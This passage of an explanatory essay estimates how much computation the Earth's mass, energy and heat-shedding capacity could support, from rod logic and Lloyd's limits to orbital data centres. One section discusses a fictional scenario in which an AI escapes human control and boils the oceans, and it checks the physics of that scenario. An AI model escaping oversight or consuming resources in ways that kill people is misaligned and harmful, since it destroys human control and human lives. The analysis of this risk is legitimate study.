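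Seet objects that friction is the wrong thing to measure, because the parts stop and start on every cycle and the machine has to recover their kinetic energy each time or lose it as heat. Seet puts this energy at several orders of magnitude above kT. Merkle and colleagues' figures for mass and speed give only about 4 kT for one lock, though a complete gate has several locks. Even 4 kT is about 700,000 times the friction loss.

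The heat the locks give off therefore depends on how much of that energy the machine recovers. The vibrating beams in atomic force microscopes are among the best tiny springs available, and they lose at least one part in 10,000 of their energy, and often one part in 1,000, for each radian of a swing (about a sixth of the full cycle).

| What the lock loses | Heat per cycle | Heat from a kilogram of locks |
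|---|---|---|
| Friction in the hinges only | 2.4 × 10^-26 joules | 1.3 kilowatts |
| One part in 1,000 of its energy of motion per radian | 1.1 × 10^-22 joules | 6 megawatts |
| All its energy of motion, twice per cycle | 3.5 × 10^-20 joules | 2 gigawatts |

Seet expects real gates to lose more energy than microscope beams, because they bend more and losses grow with speed. Even in the table's worst case, though, a lock would give off only about 12 times the Landauer limit. The objection rules out the highest efficiency estimates, but the hinged design would still be far more efficient than present chips.

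### Lighter parts

Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022), in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, tried to avoid the problem by making the parts so light that their motion adds little to their random thermal jostling. An external rotating field drives them. In simulations at up to 2.87 gigahertz, a gate and the parts that drive it had at most 0.3 kT more kinetic energy than at rest.

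Momentum cannot carry such light parts into place, so each position has to hold them against random knocks. Connecting the gates directly caused too many errors. The team got a half-adder, a circuit that adds two bits, to work by operating the gates in stages and including parts that boosted the signal. The simulation treats groups of atoms as rigid beads and leaves out the energy needed to produce the rotating field, on the grounds that many circuits could share the field.

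Chemists cannot yet make these gates efficiently, and nobody has made a molecular version of Merkle and colleagues' design. The closest devices anyone has built are much simpler. In 1996 researchers at IBM in Zurich slid ball-shaped carbon molecules along a copper surface like beads on an abacus. In another experiment that year, researchers operated a reversible mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across.

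Merkle and colleagues calculate that a mechanical equivalent of Intel's 4004, a very simple calculator chip from 1971, would cover a square 2.8 centimetres wide if made with existing commercial methods. Freitas estimates that a rod-logic processor of similar complexity would fit in a cube 33 nanometres wide.

### From chips to Lloyd's limit

Lloyd's figure is a billion times the rate of gate movements in a kilogram of rod logic, because it assumes a thousand times as many switches per kilogram, each working a million times faster. If every operation erased a bit at 300 K, Lloyd's kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. To give off no more heat than a kilogram of rod logic, it would have to erase at most one bit in every 50 billion operations.

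The rates below are for different kinds of operations. A 16-bit FLOP takes roughly a thousand bit operations, and a rod-logic instruction can involve up to a million gates.

| Computer | What counts as one operation | Per second per kilogram | Per second per watt | Basis | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | A 16-bit FLOP | 7 × 10^17 (silicon only) | 1.4 × 10^12 | Built | Circuit board, power supply, cooling |
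| Limit for ordinary chips | A 16-bit FLOP | No estimate | 3 × 10^14 | Calculation | Main memory, power supply, cooling |
| Rod logic | An instruction | 10^25 | 2 × 10^16 | Calculation | Power supply, cooling |
| Bars and hinges | One movement of a lock | 6 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^19 to 4 × 10^25 | Simulated friction, calculated motion | Clock, power supply, cooling |
| Lloyd's solid kilogram | One bit flip | 10^40 | 3 × 10^20 if every flip erases a bit; more if reversible | Theoretical estimate | Wiring, power supply, cooling |

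## How much computation could the Earth's mass yield?

The simplest way to estimate how much the Earth could compute is to multiply its mass, 6 × 10^24 kilograms, by a rate of computation per kilogram. Bremermann's limit gives 8 × 10^74 bits per second. Other rates give from about 10^40 to more than 10^75 steps per second, depending on what the planet is assumed to have been turned into.

### From one kilogram to a planet

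The highest estimate uses the rate for Lloyd's ultimate laptop:

(5.4 × 10^50) × (6 × 10^24) = 3 × 10^75 operations per second.

This assumes that the whole planet has become light and that someone controls its exact state. The light would carry 5.4 × 10^41 joules, as much energy as the Sun emits in 44 million years. Without walls, it would escape an Earth-sized ball in about a fiftieth of a second.

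If the Earth stays solid, Lloyd's figures for ordinary matter apply, with 10^25 atoms per kilogram each flipping a bit 10^15 times a second:

10^25 × 10^15 × (6 × 10^24) = 6 × 10^64 operations per second.

The Earth has about 1.3 × 10^50 atoms, roughly twice as many as this round figure implies, so 10^65 would be just as fair. The same multiplication works for the designs and products covered earlier:

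| What the Earth becomes | Rate per kilogram | Rate for the Earth | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, at the limit set by its energy | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3 × 10^75 | Bit flips |
| Solid matter with a bit on every atom | 10^40 | 6 × 10^64 | Bit flips |
| Bars and hinges | 6 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^53 | Lock movements |
| Rod logic | 10^25 | 6 × 10^49 | Instructions |
| H100 silicon, without boards or heat sinks | 7 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^42 | 16-bit FLOPs |
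| Complete H100s | 10^15 | 6 × 10^39 | 16-bit FLOPs |

Codebreaking illustrates these gaps. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. On the very generous assumption that testing a value takes one operation, the Earth converted to light could try them all in about 36 seconds, while the solid Earth storing one bit on each atom would need about 60,000 years.

### Where Bostrom's 10^42 comes from

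The best-known figure for a planet-sized computer is far below most of these. Bostrom (2003) gives 10^42 operations per second for a computer with about the mass of a large planet in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. He needed a cautious number to show that a future civilisation would have enough computing power to simulate all of human history.

He estimated that the simulation would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, assuming 100 billion people living 50 years each and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. Multiplying those inputs actually gives about 10^34 to 10^37. The error doesn't affect the argument, since a computer performing 10^42 operations per second would still finish in about 15 microseconds, and an Earth's mass of H100s in a few thousandths of a second.

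The paper doesn't derive the 10^42. It cites a 1999 manuscript on "Matrioshka brains" by Robert Bradbury, who coined the term for a set of computers nested in shells around a star. The figure is easy to reconstruct from numbers in circulation at the time:

1. Drexler's sugar-cube computer performs 10^21 instructions per second. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, has a computer of that size using 10^5 watts. That makes 10^16 instructions per joule.
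2. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts.
3. Multiplying the two gives 4 × 10^42 instructions per second, or about 10^42 after some losses.

A second message, *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury 1999), supports this reading. It puts the capacity of a Matrioshka brain at 10^15 to 10^16 times that of the whole human population. If such a brain performs 10^42 operations per second, each of the six billion people then alive would perform between 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^17 operations per second, close to the higher of Bostrom's estimates for a human brain.

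So the figure of 10^42 almost certainly reflects how much computation a star can power, and depends little on the computer's mass. Rod logic could reach that rate with 10^17 kilograms, about a sixty-millionth of the Earth's mass. A 1999 mailing-list post, *RE: Jupiter brain substrate*, scales by volume instead. It assumes that computers fill a tenth of a Jupiter-sized ball and that each cubic centimetre of them runs at 10^14 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The total is about 10^43 MIPS, or 10^49 instructions per second, which is ten million times Bostrom's figure for an object of similar size. At Bradbury's 10^16 instructions per joule, it would need the power of more than two million Suns.

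Bradbury did not mean a solid planet either. He called planet-sized computers an obsolete concept because one that used a star's full output would melt, and he estimated that more than 99.999% of its power would go into pumping coolant. The "large planet" in Bostrom's sentence is best read as the amount of material in the shells. Bostrom reasonably treats 10^42 as a conservative figure based on known design principles, but the figure rests on an unbuilt computer design and a manuscript that Bradbury described as "a collection of notes".

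### Why the estimates are so far apart

The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of about 5 × 10^35. Most of that comes from a few large steps:

- **Light to solid matter: 5 × 10^10.** Solid matter can put only about one 50-billionth of its rest energy to work flipping bits.
- **Solid matter to rod logic: 10^15.** Fewer and slower switches account for a factor of a billion. The remaining factor of a million is only a change of units, from bit flips to instructions.
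- **Rod logic to H100 silicon: about 10^7.** A kilogram of rod logic would contain 10^22 gates. A kilogram of H100 silicon has about 5 × 10^13 transistors, because nearly all of the silicon is just a support for a very thin working layer. The transistors make up some of the difference by switching faster.
- **Bare silicon to the complete product: about 700.** The rest is circuit board, memory, casing and heat sink.

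The first factor depends on whether anyone can turn ordinary matter into energy and control the result, which may never be possible. The third depends on manufacturing, and stacking layers of transistors would reduce it.

The top two rows are upper limits, and the lower rows are extrapolations from real machines or detailed designs, so none of the figures is a forecast. The extrapolations assume that a whole planet could perform as well per gram as a small sample whose power supply and cooling are elsewhere. An Earth's mass of complete H100s would give off 11 times as much heat as the Sun, and the same mass of rod logic would give off about nine million times as much as the Sun. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* concludes that any planet-sized system would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of passive storage.

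### How much the Earth could remember

The Earth's radius is 6.4 × 10^6 metres. With a rest energy of 5.4 × 10^41 joules, the Bekenstein bound is

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) ≈ 10^75 bits.

The Earth's memory limit in bits is close to its speed limit in operations per second only because of the Earth's size. Dividing the speed limit by the memory limit cancels the mass and leaves c ln 2/(π²R), where R is the planet's radius. For the Earth, this is about three flips per bit per second. A smaller planet would have a higher ratio.

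The bound also changes if the same matter is divided up. If we broke the Earth into one-kilogram balls, each with a radius of 10 centimetres, the total mass would stay the same, but their separate bounds would add up to 1.6 × 10^67 bits, about 60 million times less than the bound for the whole Earth.

More physically realistic assumptions give much smaller numbers. Storing one bit per atom would give the Earth about 10^50 bits. Lloyd's calculation for the ultimate laptop, applied to a ball of light with the Earth's mass and volume, gives a temperature of 9 × 10^8 K and a memory of 8 × 10^55 bits. Compressing the Earth into a black hole with a radius of 9 millimetres would allow 1.4 × 10^66 bits.

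### A fixed stock of erasures

A rate says nothing about how long a machine can keep going. If a computer could turn the Earth's entire mass into energy and spend it all on erasing bits at 300 K, it could afford

(5.4 × 10^41) / (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 2 × 10^62 erasures.

At 3 K, the Earth's mass-energy would allow a hundred times as many bit erasures as at 300 K. Each total covers the whole life of the machine, which would have to consume itself as fuel. If the solid Earth stored a bit on every atom and ran at 6 × 10^64 operations per second, with every operation erasing a bit, it would reach the 300 K total in three thousandths of a second. An Earth made of rod-logic computers, drawing 600 megawatts per kilogram, would last less than five years and execute about 10^58 instructions.

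Releasing all of the Earth's rest energy would require something like antimatter. Ordinary nuclear reactions release energy by fusing light elements into heavier ones, up to about iron, or by splitting very heavy ones. About a third of the Earth is already iron. Fusing all its oxygen, magnesium and silicon into iron would release about 0.04% of the planet's rest energy, enough for about 7 × 10^58 erasures at 300 K, but nobody knows how to run those reactions in a power station. Reversible computing would get more computation from either amount of energy.

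### What the Earth is made of

For the very highest estimate, composition is irrelevant, because a kilogram of iron has the same rest energy as a kilogram of anything else. It matters a great deal for machines that have to stay solid. Four elements make up more than 90% of the Earth, but the crust has a different mix from the planet as a whole:

| Element | Share of the Earth's mass | Share of the crust's mass | Possible use in a computer |
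|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 32% | 5% | Magnetic memory, structure |
| Oxygen | 30% | 46% | Insulation, combined with silicon as glass |
| Silicon | 16% | 28% | Transistors |
| Magnesium | 15% | 2–3% | Light structural parts |
| Aluminium | 1.6% | 8% | Wires, heat sinks |
| Carbon | Perhaps 0.1% | About 0.3% | Diamond-like parts, nanotubes |

Silicon is plentiful. If all the silicon in the planet went into H100-type chips, they would perform about 6 × 10^41 FLOPs per second, a sixth of the figure for an Earth made entirely of silicon. The other parts of a computer are harder to supply. Copper, for example, makes up less than a hundredth of 1% of the crust, so building present-day hardware on this scale would use up the copper for wiring long before the silicon for chips.

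Carbon supply is the main problem for Drexler's rod logic and for the bars and hinges, since both designs use diamond-like or nanotube parts. The Earth's total carbon is uncertain because much of it may be dissolved in the core, which nobody can sample. The accessible carbon, about 7.5 × 10^19 kilograms, is mostly in limestone and old organic matter in sedimentary rock. Living things hold less than one part in 100,000 of that.

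That is roughly one part in 80,000 of the planet's mass, but it would make a layer of diamond about 40 metres thick over the whole surface. Built into rod logic, it would perform nearly 10^45 instructions per second. The Earth has too little carbon to be converted entirely into rod logic, but enough for a rod-logic computer several hundred times faster than Bostrom's. Designers might also use sapphire, which is aluminium oxide and very stiff, but the performance figures are for carbon and would have to be recalculated.

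The Earth's composition is also a problem for Lloyd's solid computer. Most of his examples of single-atom memory use the spin of the nucleus, or states of the atom that depend on that spin. A nucleus with even numbers of both protons and neutrons has no spin in its normal state, and the most common isotopes of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium all have such nuclei. Only about one in twenty of the Earth's atoms would be suitable. The rest would have to store bits another way, such as in the spin of an electron.

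### The whole planet or its surface

Nearly all of the Earth's mass is in places where no known computer could work. The crust makes up only about 0.5% of that mass. The deepest hole drilled, on Russia's Kola Peninsula, went down 12 kilometres, about a five-hundredth of the way to the centre, and the rock at the bottom was at 180 °C. At the centre the temperature is between 5,000 and 6,000 K and the pressure is 3.6 million atmospheres. Silicon melts at 1,687 K under ordinary pressure. Any computer that survived at the centre would have to release nearly 20 times as much heat for each bit it erased as one at room temperature.

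Cooling the interior would not remove the pressure, which comes from the weight of the material above. A ball of rod logic with the Earth's mass would be less dense than the Earth and about 50% wider, but the pressure at its centre would still be around 300,000 atmospheres. Solid diamond can withstand that pressure, but nanometre-wide rods that have to slide past one another, with coolant channels between them, probably could not.

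Converting the whole planet therefore means taking it apart and spreading the pieces out in space. Lifting all that material against the Earth's own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, the Sun's entire output for a week. Converting the surface is a much smaller project, and it leaves the planet where it is:

| Material | Mass (kilograms) | With a bit on every atom (operations per second) | As rod logic (instructions per second) |
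|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Earth | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^64 | 6 × 10^49 |
| Crust | 3 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^62 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Accessible carbon | 7.5 × 10^19 | 7.5 × 10^59 | 7.5 × 10^44 |
| Top kilometre of rock | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^58 | 1.4 × 10^43 |

The rod-logic column does not account for the shortage of carbon, except in the row for carbon itself. Using only the top kilometre instead of the whole planet reduces the yield by a factor of four million, which is much smaller than the differences between technologies. The top kilometre of rock with a bit on every atom would far outperform an entire planet of rod logic.

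For the same reason, a builder with good technology would not need to dig deep. The 10^17 kilograms of rod logic that could match Bostrom's 10^42 operations per second would cover the Earth's surface to a depth of 13 centimetres. Running it would take about a sixth of the Sun's total output, and the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of that output.

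## Would energy, matter or heat rejection run out first?

Heat is the first limit for a computer that stays on the Earth and erases bits as ordinary chips do. The oceans contain enough fuel to run such a machine for over a million years, but less than a kilogram of today's hardware per square metre would give off as much heat as the planet's surface can shed at room temperature. Only a reversible computer could make good use of much more matter.

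### The energy supply

The Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and reflects about 30% of it. It absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10^17 watts, an average of 238 watts per square metre over the whole globe, day and night. By comparison, Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put human energy use at 0.04 watts per square metre and radioactive decay inside the Earth at about 0.07.

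The largest store of fuel that engineers can realistically hope to use is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up about one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater. Fusing all of it would release about 10^31 joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 2.6 million years. Ordinary hydrogen would yield thousands of times more, but only stars can fuse it.

Taking the Earth apart would require 2.5 × 10^32 joules. Earth's deuterium would supply about 4% of that, and the sunlight Earth absorbs would take 66 million years to supply all of it.

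### How much heat the surface can shed

The only way for a computer's heat to leave the Earth is as radiation. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. At 300 K this is 460 watts, so the whole Earth could shed 2.3 × 10^17 watts. At the Landauer limit, each joule pays for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures, which allows

(2.3 × 10^17) × (3.5 × 10^20) ≈ 8 × 10^37 erasures per second,

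or roughly 10^38.

This is a best case because it assumes a bare surface with no atmosphere to trap heat. If the machine ran on fusion, it would also have to reflect all the sunlight that reached it. Otherwise, it would use about half its heat-rejection capacity to shed heat from the Sun.

Bostrom's planet-sized computer would give off 2.9 × 10^21 watts if it performed 10^42 operations per second and each one erased a bit at 300 K. To radiate that heat at 300 K, it would need more than 12,000 times the Earth's surface area. Covering the planet with fins would not help because, as Earley (2020) points out in *Engines of Parsimony*, heat leaving a folded surface still has to pass through the convex surface that encloses it, and the area of that outer surface limits how much heat can be radiated. A sphere with 12,000 times the Earth's surface area would have a radius of about 700,000 kilometres,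 slightly more than the Sun's.

Hotter radiators allow more computation. Doubling the temperature multiplies the radiated heat by 16 but also doubles the minimum heat per erasure, so the number of possible erasures goes up eightfold. Keeping the computer cool and pumping its heat to a hot radiator gives the same gain at best, because running the pump takes energy.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed by the whole Earth (watts) | Erasures per second | How long the deuterium would last |
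|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.3 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^37 | 1.4 million years |
| 600 K | 3.7 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^38 | 85,000 years |
| 1,000 K | 2.9 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^39 | 11,000 years |
| 3,695 K (tungsten melts) | 5.4 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^41 | 60 years |
| 6,900 K | 6.6 × 10^22 | 10^42 | 5 years |

Reaching 10^42 would require a surface hotter than the Sun's, which no solid could survive. Fuel also starts to matter at high temperatures, because each erasure takes more energy and a fixed stock of deuterium therefore allows fewer of them. A machine with 1,000 K radiators would work 37 times faster than one at 300 K but would complete less than a third as many erasures before the fuel ran out.

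A solar-powered machine can't use more than the 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach Earth, so its energy and heat limits are nearly the same.

### How little hardware fills the budget

Two H100s on every three square metres of the Earth, oceans included, would use up the whole heat budget at 300 K.

| Hardware | Heat per kilogram | Mass per square metre | Mass for the whole Earth | Total rate |
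|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete H100s | 700 watts | 0.66 kg | 3.3 × 10^14 kg | 3 × 10^29 FLOPs per second |
| Rod logic | 600 megawatts | 0.8 milligrams | 390,000 tonnes | 4 × 10^33 instructions per second |
| Lloyd's solid computer, erasing a bit at every step | 3 × 10^19 watts | 1.6 × 10^-17 kg | 8 grams | 8 × 10^37 operations per second |

The H100s would weigh as much as all the steel the world makes in about 170 years, but less than one ten-billionth of the planet's mass. The rod logic would fit into one or two large oil tankers. Spread evenly, it would amount to about 7,700 of Drexler's microscopic processors per square millimetre.

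More efficient chips would increase the amount of computation without needing more material. At the efficiency limit Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary transistors, computers could perform 7 × 10^31 FLOPs per second while giving off the same heat.

So multiplying the Earth's whole mass by a rate per kilogram gives a total rate that no irreversible machine could sustain. Earley makes the same point about large computers in general. If they erase information, only a volume equivalent to a thin outer shell can compute, and the inside can at most store data that rarely changes.

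### When more matter still helps

Reversible computers are the exception, because their heat per step falls as they slow down. Suppose a device running at r steps per second gives off br joules per step, where b is a constant that depends on the design. It then needs br² watts. If N devices share P watts equally, each can run at √(P/bN) steps per second, and together they perform

N × √(P/bN) = √(NP/b) steps per second.

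With fixed power, the total rate of computation is proportional to √N, where N is the number of devices. Four times as many devices, each running at half the speed, perform twice as many operations per second.

Earley showed that, for any design, a computer's total rate of computation can grow at most in proportion to √(AV), where A is its outer area and V is its volume. The power it can use depends on its area, and the number of devices depends on its volume. Doubling a computer's width multiplies the best possible rate by 4 for an irreversible machine and by about 5.7 for a reversible one. The quantum speed limit alone would allow a factor of 8.

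Even a machine with no friction would probably fall short of that factor of 8, because correcting its errors would give off heat. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined one made of perfectly hard billiard balls, which would compute by bouncing off each other and off fixed walls. Charles Bennett calculated that the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions, so the paths would need repeated correction.

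Frequent checks partly solve this problem in quantum machines. If the checks are frequent enough, the chance of an error between two checks grows with the square of the time between them, so checking ten times as often cuts the total number of errors to a tenth. But each check is also an operation that needs energy. Earley worked out the best balance between energy for checking and heat from errors, and the result was again √(AV).

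Rod logic could do far more computation within the Earth's 300 K heat budget if it used many more gates and ran them more slowly. At the full speed of a billion movements per second, 1.8 million tonnes of gates, without the registers that erase bits, would fill the budget and make 1.8 × 10^40 movements per second. The Earth's accessible carbon is enough for about 40 billion times as many gates. If the heat per movement fell in proportion to speed, each of those gates could move about 5,000 times a second on the same total power. Together they would make 4 × 10^45 movements per second, 200,000 times as many as the smaller machine.

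A reversible machine with so many gates could tolerate very few errors, because correcting them means erasing bits, which releases heat. Even if nothing else gave off heat, the heat budget would let each gate erase only one bit about every two and a half hours. Cosmic rays and ageing parts cause errors at a rate that doesn't fall when the machine slows down. A job whose steps must run in sequence would also run 200,000 times slower. Still, a good enough reversible machine could use most of the carbon in the Earth's rocks, whereas an irreversible one would run out of cooling after the first few hundred thousand tonnes.

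### How much waste heat life could stand

A surface at 300 K is only 12 degrees warmer than the Earth's present average of 288 K, but the difference matters a great deal to living things. Balbi and Lingam set the absorbed sunlight plus the waste heat, Q, equal to the heat that escapes to space. If the atmosphere and the planet's reflectivity stay as they are, the warming is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1] kelvins,

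with Q in watts per square metre. Today's 0.04 watts warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts, nearly 70 times as much.

Balbi and Lingam use two main thresholds. Some ecological models suggest that a rapid warming of about 6 K could make biodiversity collapse worldwide, because species depend on one another. At about 42 K the planet may enter a "moist greenhouse", in which water vapour rises high into the atmosphere and the oceans are gradually lost to space. They also cite an estimate that 12 K would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals. The formula gives the waste heat that would produce each of these:

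| Warming | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Multiple of today's energy use | Time to reach it at 2% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 20 | 500 | 315 years |
| 12 K | 42 | 1,000 | 350 years |
| 42 K | 172 | 4,300 | 420 years |
| 85 K (surface at 100 °C) | 430 | 11,000 | 470 years |

The last column assumes that all the energy comes from sources such as fusion or fossil fuels, which add new heat. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. Balbi and Lingam find that even 1% annual growth would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of growth. At 2% growth, cutting the waste heat tenfold would delay this by only 116 years.

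The model is simple and probably underestimates warming. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre, it predicts 0.36 K of warming, while detailed climate simulations predict 0.44 to 0.54 K. The gap would be much wider at high temperatures. Climate models suggest that a hot atmosphere full of steam can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre to space. If so, about 50 watts of waste heat per square metre, instead of 430, would start the oceans boiling away.

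Solar power adds less heat, but it still adds some. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power for computing thermodynamically safe because they only redirect heat that was already arriving. But Balbi and Lingam point out that dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. With perfectly black panels, this extra heat equals 30% of the power collected. Covering the whole Earth with them would warm it by 27 K and leave no sunlight for plants.

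Forecasts based on AI's recent growth are much shorter. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) defines the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat heats the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) reports the paper's result that growth of 15% a year, AI's recent rate, would reach this limit in 67 years.

That figure implies growth by a factor of about 22,000. AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 50 gigawatts, and 22,000 times that would warm the planet by less than a degree. The factor makes sense only if it applies to all human energy use, which means the forecast assumes that cars, factories and home heating will grow as fast as AI. Starting from AI's own consumption would add about 40 years, bringing the result close to an estimate by the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and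 colleagues, reported in Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), that computing will need the Earth's entire power input in about a century. The arithmetic is sound, but growth may well stop long before then.

### The 6.5-year countdown

A second paper by Zhu and Zhu, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), has a far more alarming number. It warns that heat from human activity will breach critical planetary thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and proposes treating AI's heat as a new "planetary boundary". The calculation has three steps:

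1. The world is about 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming. Warming the Earth's climate system by one degree takes 4.76 × 10^23 joules, so the remaining margin is 1.42 × 10^23 joules.
2. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it gives off, which adds up to 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 6.5 years.

The division is correct, but hardly any of the heat in step 2 comes from AI or any other machines. It is mostly heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. The paper calls AI's direct heat a minor factor at present and carbon emissions the main driver. It also describes the 6.5 years as what would happen without AI.

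AI's 50 gigawatts produce 1.6 × 10^18 joules of heat a year, about one 14,000th of the total in step 2. At that rate, AI's heat alone would take 90,000 years to use up the margin. If AI's power use tripled every year for 6.5 years, it would reach three times humanity's present energy use, but the heat released over those years would use up only 1.3% of the margin.

Zhu and Zhu also suggest that unrestrained AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat to do that, AI would have to use an average of 10 to 20 times as much energy as humanity uses now, starting almost immediately. AI could speed up warming by causing people to burn more gas and coal, but the problem would then be carbon dioxide, not waste heat.

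### Could machines boil the oceans?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes human control. In the story, according to a review in The Spectator, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil as the planet heats to temperatures that only machines can withstand.

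The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms of water. Heating it all to 100 °C would take 5 × 10^26 joules, and turning it into steam would take another 3.2 × 10^27. The oceans' deuterium could supply more than 2,000 times the total of 3.7 × 10^27 joules, so there is plenty of fuel.

Boiling away the oceans within a year would take 1.2 × 10^20 watts, a thousand times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If self-copying generators started from a single one-kilowatt machine and doubled in number every hour, they would reach that power after 57 doublings, in less than two and a half days. That copying rate is the boldest assumption in this scenario. Once the water had gone, the same power would keep the surface at about 1,400 K, far too hot for silicon chips, so the machines would need more heat-resistant hardware or a slower pace.

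A computer performing 10^42 erasures per second would produce enough heat to bring the oceans to the boil in about two days and boil them dry in about two weeks if it used them as coolant.

The physics therefore allows the scenario, given working fusion and very fast copying, but it is less clear whether a machine would gain much from it. A machine confined to Earth would gain much, because hotter radiators allow more erasures. But a machine that could soon build in space would have far more room for radiators there, and if moving took only days, boiling the oceans would gain it only days of extra computing.

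People would die long before the water boiled. Soares argues on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs that don't care about people use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Heat is one way this could happen, since a thousand times today's energy use would make large areas unlivable.

Keeping people alive would take little energy, but it would also require keeping the planet cool. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total, at 100 watts each. That is one part in 150,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. A fusion-powered computer that kept the warming below 6 K could erase only about 4 × 10^36 bits per second, a twentieth of what a bare surface at 300 K would allow and about an eight-hundredth of what 1,000 K radiators would. An irreversible machine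 confined to the Earth's surface would therefore have to give up nearly all of its possible computing to spare people.

### Cooling by radiation alone

Moving the computers off the planet would ease this conflict, and companies are already considering it for other reasons. In their first paper, Zhu and Zhu discuss Elon Musk's proposal for data centres in orbit. Space is cold, but it has no air or water to carry heat away, so they expect data centres drawing gigawatts to need radiators covering several square kilometres.

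A flat plate in space at 300 K radiates 460 watts per square metre from each side, so radiating one gigawatt takes about 1.1 square kilometres of plate, ignoring heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth. At 350 K, which is warm but bearable for chips, about half that area would be enough. Solar panels with 25% efficiency would need about 3 square kilometres per gigawatt. A single H100 would need about three-quarters of a square metre of radiator, so the obstacles are weight and plumbing rather than any physical law.

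Zhu and Zhu add that the heat released by launching a data centre must be subtracted from the heat it keeps off the Earth. A rocket the size of SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, releasing 5 × 10^13 joules, to lift about 100 tonnes. If each kilogram of the payload supported 100 watts of computing, the payload would take about two months to keep that much heat off the Earth.

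Heat rejection would still limit very large computers in orbit near the Earth. Plates that face one another absorb each other's heat, so Earley's rule about the outer surface also applies to a swarm of satellites. A sphere extending to geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, has 44 times the Earth's surface area. Filled with computers at 300 K, it could shed the heat of about 4 × 10^39 erasures per second, about 300 times too few for Bostrom's 10^42.

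## How large can a computer be before signal delay splits it up?

Spreading a computer out makes it easier to cool but harder to coordinate. Light takes 0.28 seconds to cross a sphere that extends to geostationary orbit, and a 2-gigahertz processor completes more than 500 million cycles in that time. A machine that size could still compute, but its parts could rarely use the same up-to-date information.

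### How long a signal takes

Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so these are the shortest possible one-way delays:

| Distance | Delay | Cycles of a 2-gigahertz processor |
|---|---|---|
| Across the silicon of an H100 (3 cm) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 |
| Across a large data centre (300 m) | 1 microsecond | 2,000 |
| Through the centre of the Earth (12,700 km) | 43 milliseconds | 85 million |
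| Around the surface to the far side (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 134 million |

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so a message takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the world. In *Fermi Paradox and Transcension*, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2012) gave the same figure for long-distance internet traffic and estimated that each router on the way adds about 0.1 milliseconds.

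Signals travel even more slowly through the wires inside a chip. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* assumes a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a signal takes a nanosecond, or two clock cycles, to cross an H100. So even a single large chip can't act as one unit within one cycle, and its designers divide it into blocks that do most of their work locally.

### Lloyd's measure of parallelism

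Lloyd compares the time light takes to cross a computer of radius R with the time one of its bits takes to flip:

t_com / t_flip = (2R/c) / t_flip.

The ultimate laptop is about 10 centimetres wide, so light crosses it in a third of a nanosecond. Each bit flips 2.5 × 10^19 times a second, or about 10^10 times while light crosses the laptop. During one flip, light travels 12 trillionths of a metre, past about three neighbouring bits.

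If every step of a job needed a fresh answer from the far side of the laptop, each bit could flip ten billion times during a single step. The laptop can therefore use its full speed only on work that splits into a huge number of parts, each relying on information already close by. The highest error rate the laptop could tolerate is roughly the inverse of that number, or one in ten billion.

Squeezing the laptop helps little. If it were a ten-thousandth as wide, signals would cross it 10,000 times faster, but each bit would also flip 1,000 times faster, so the ratio of crossing time to flip time would fall only tenfold. Lloyd concludes that only a black hole would compute entirely in series.

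The same comparison works for slower machines if we replace the flip with whatever counts as one step. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of notes based on a 1999 paper by Sandberg, does this for the human brain, using a width of 10 centimetres, nerve signals at 100 metres per second and steps of a millisecond:

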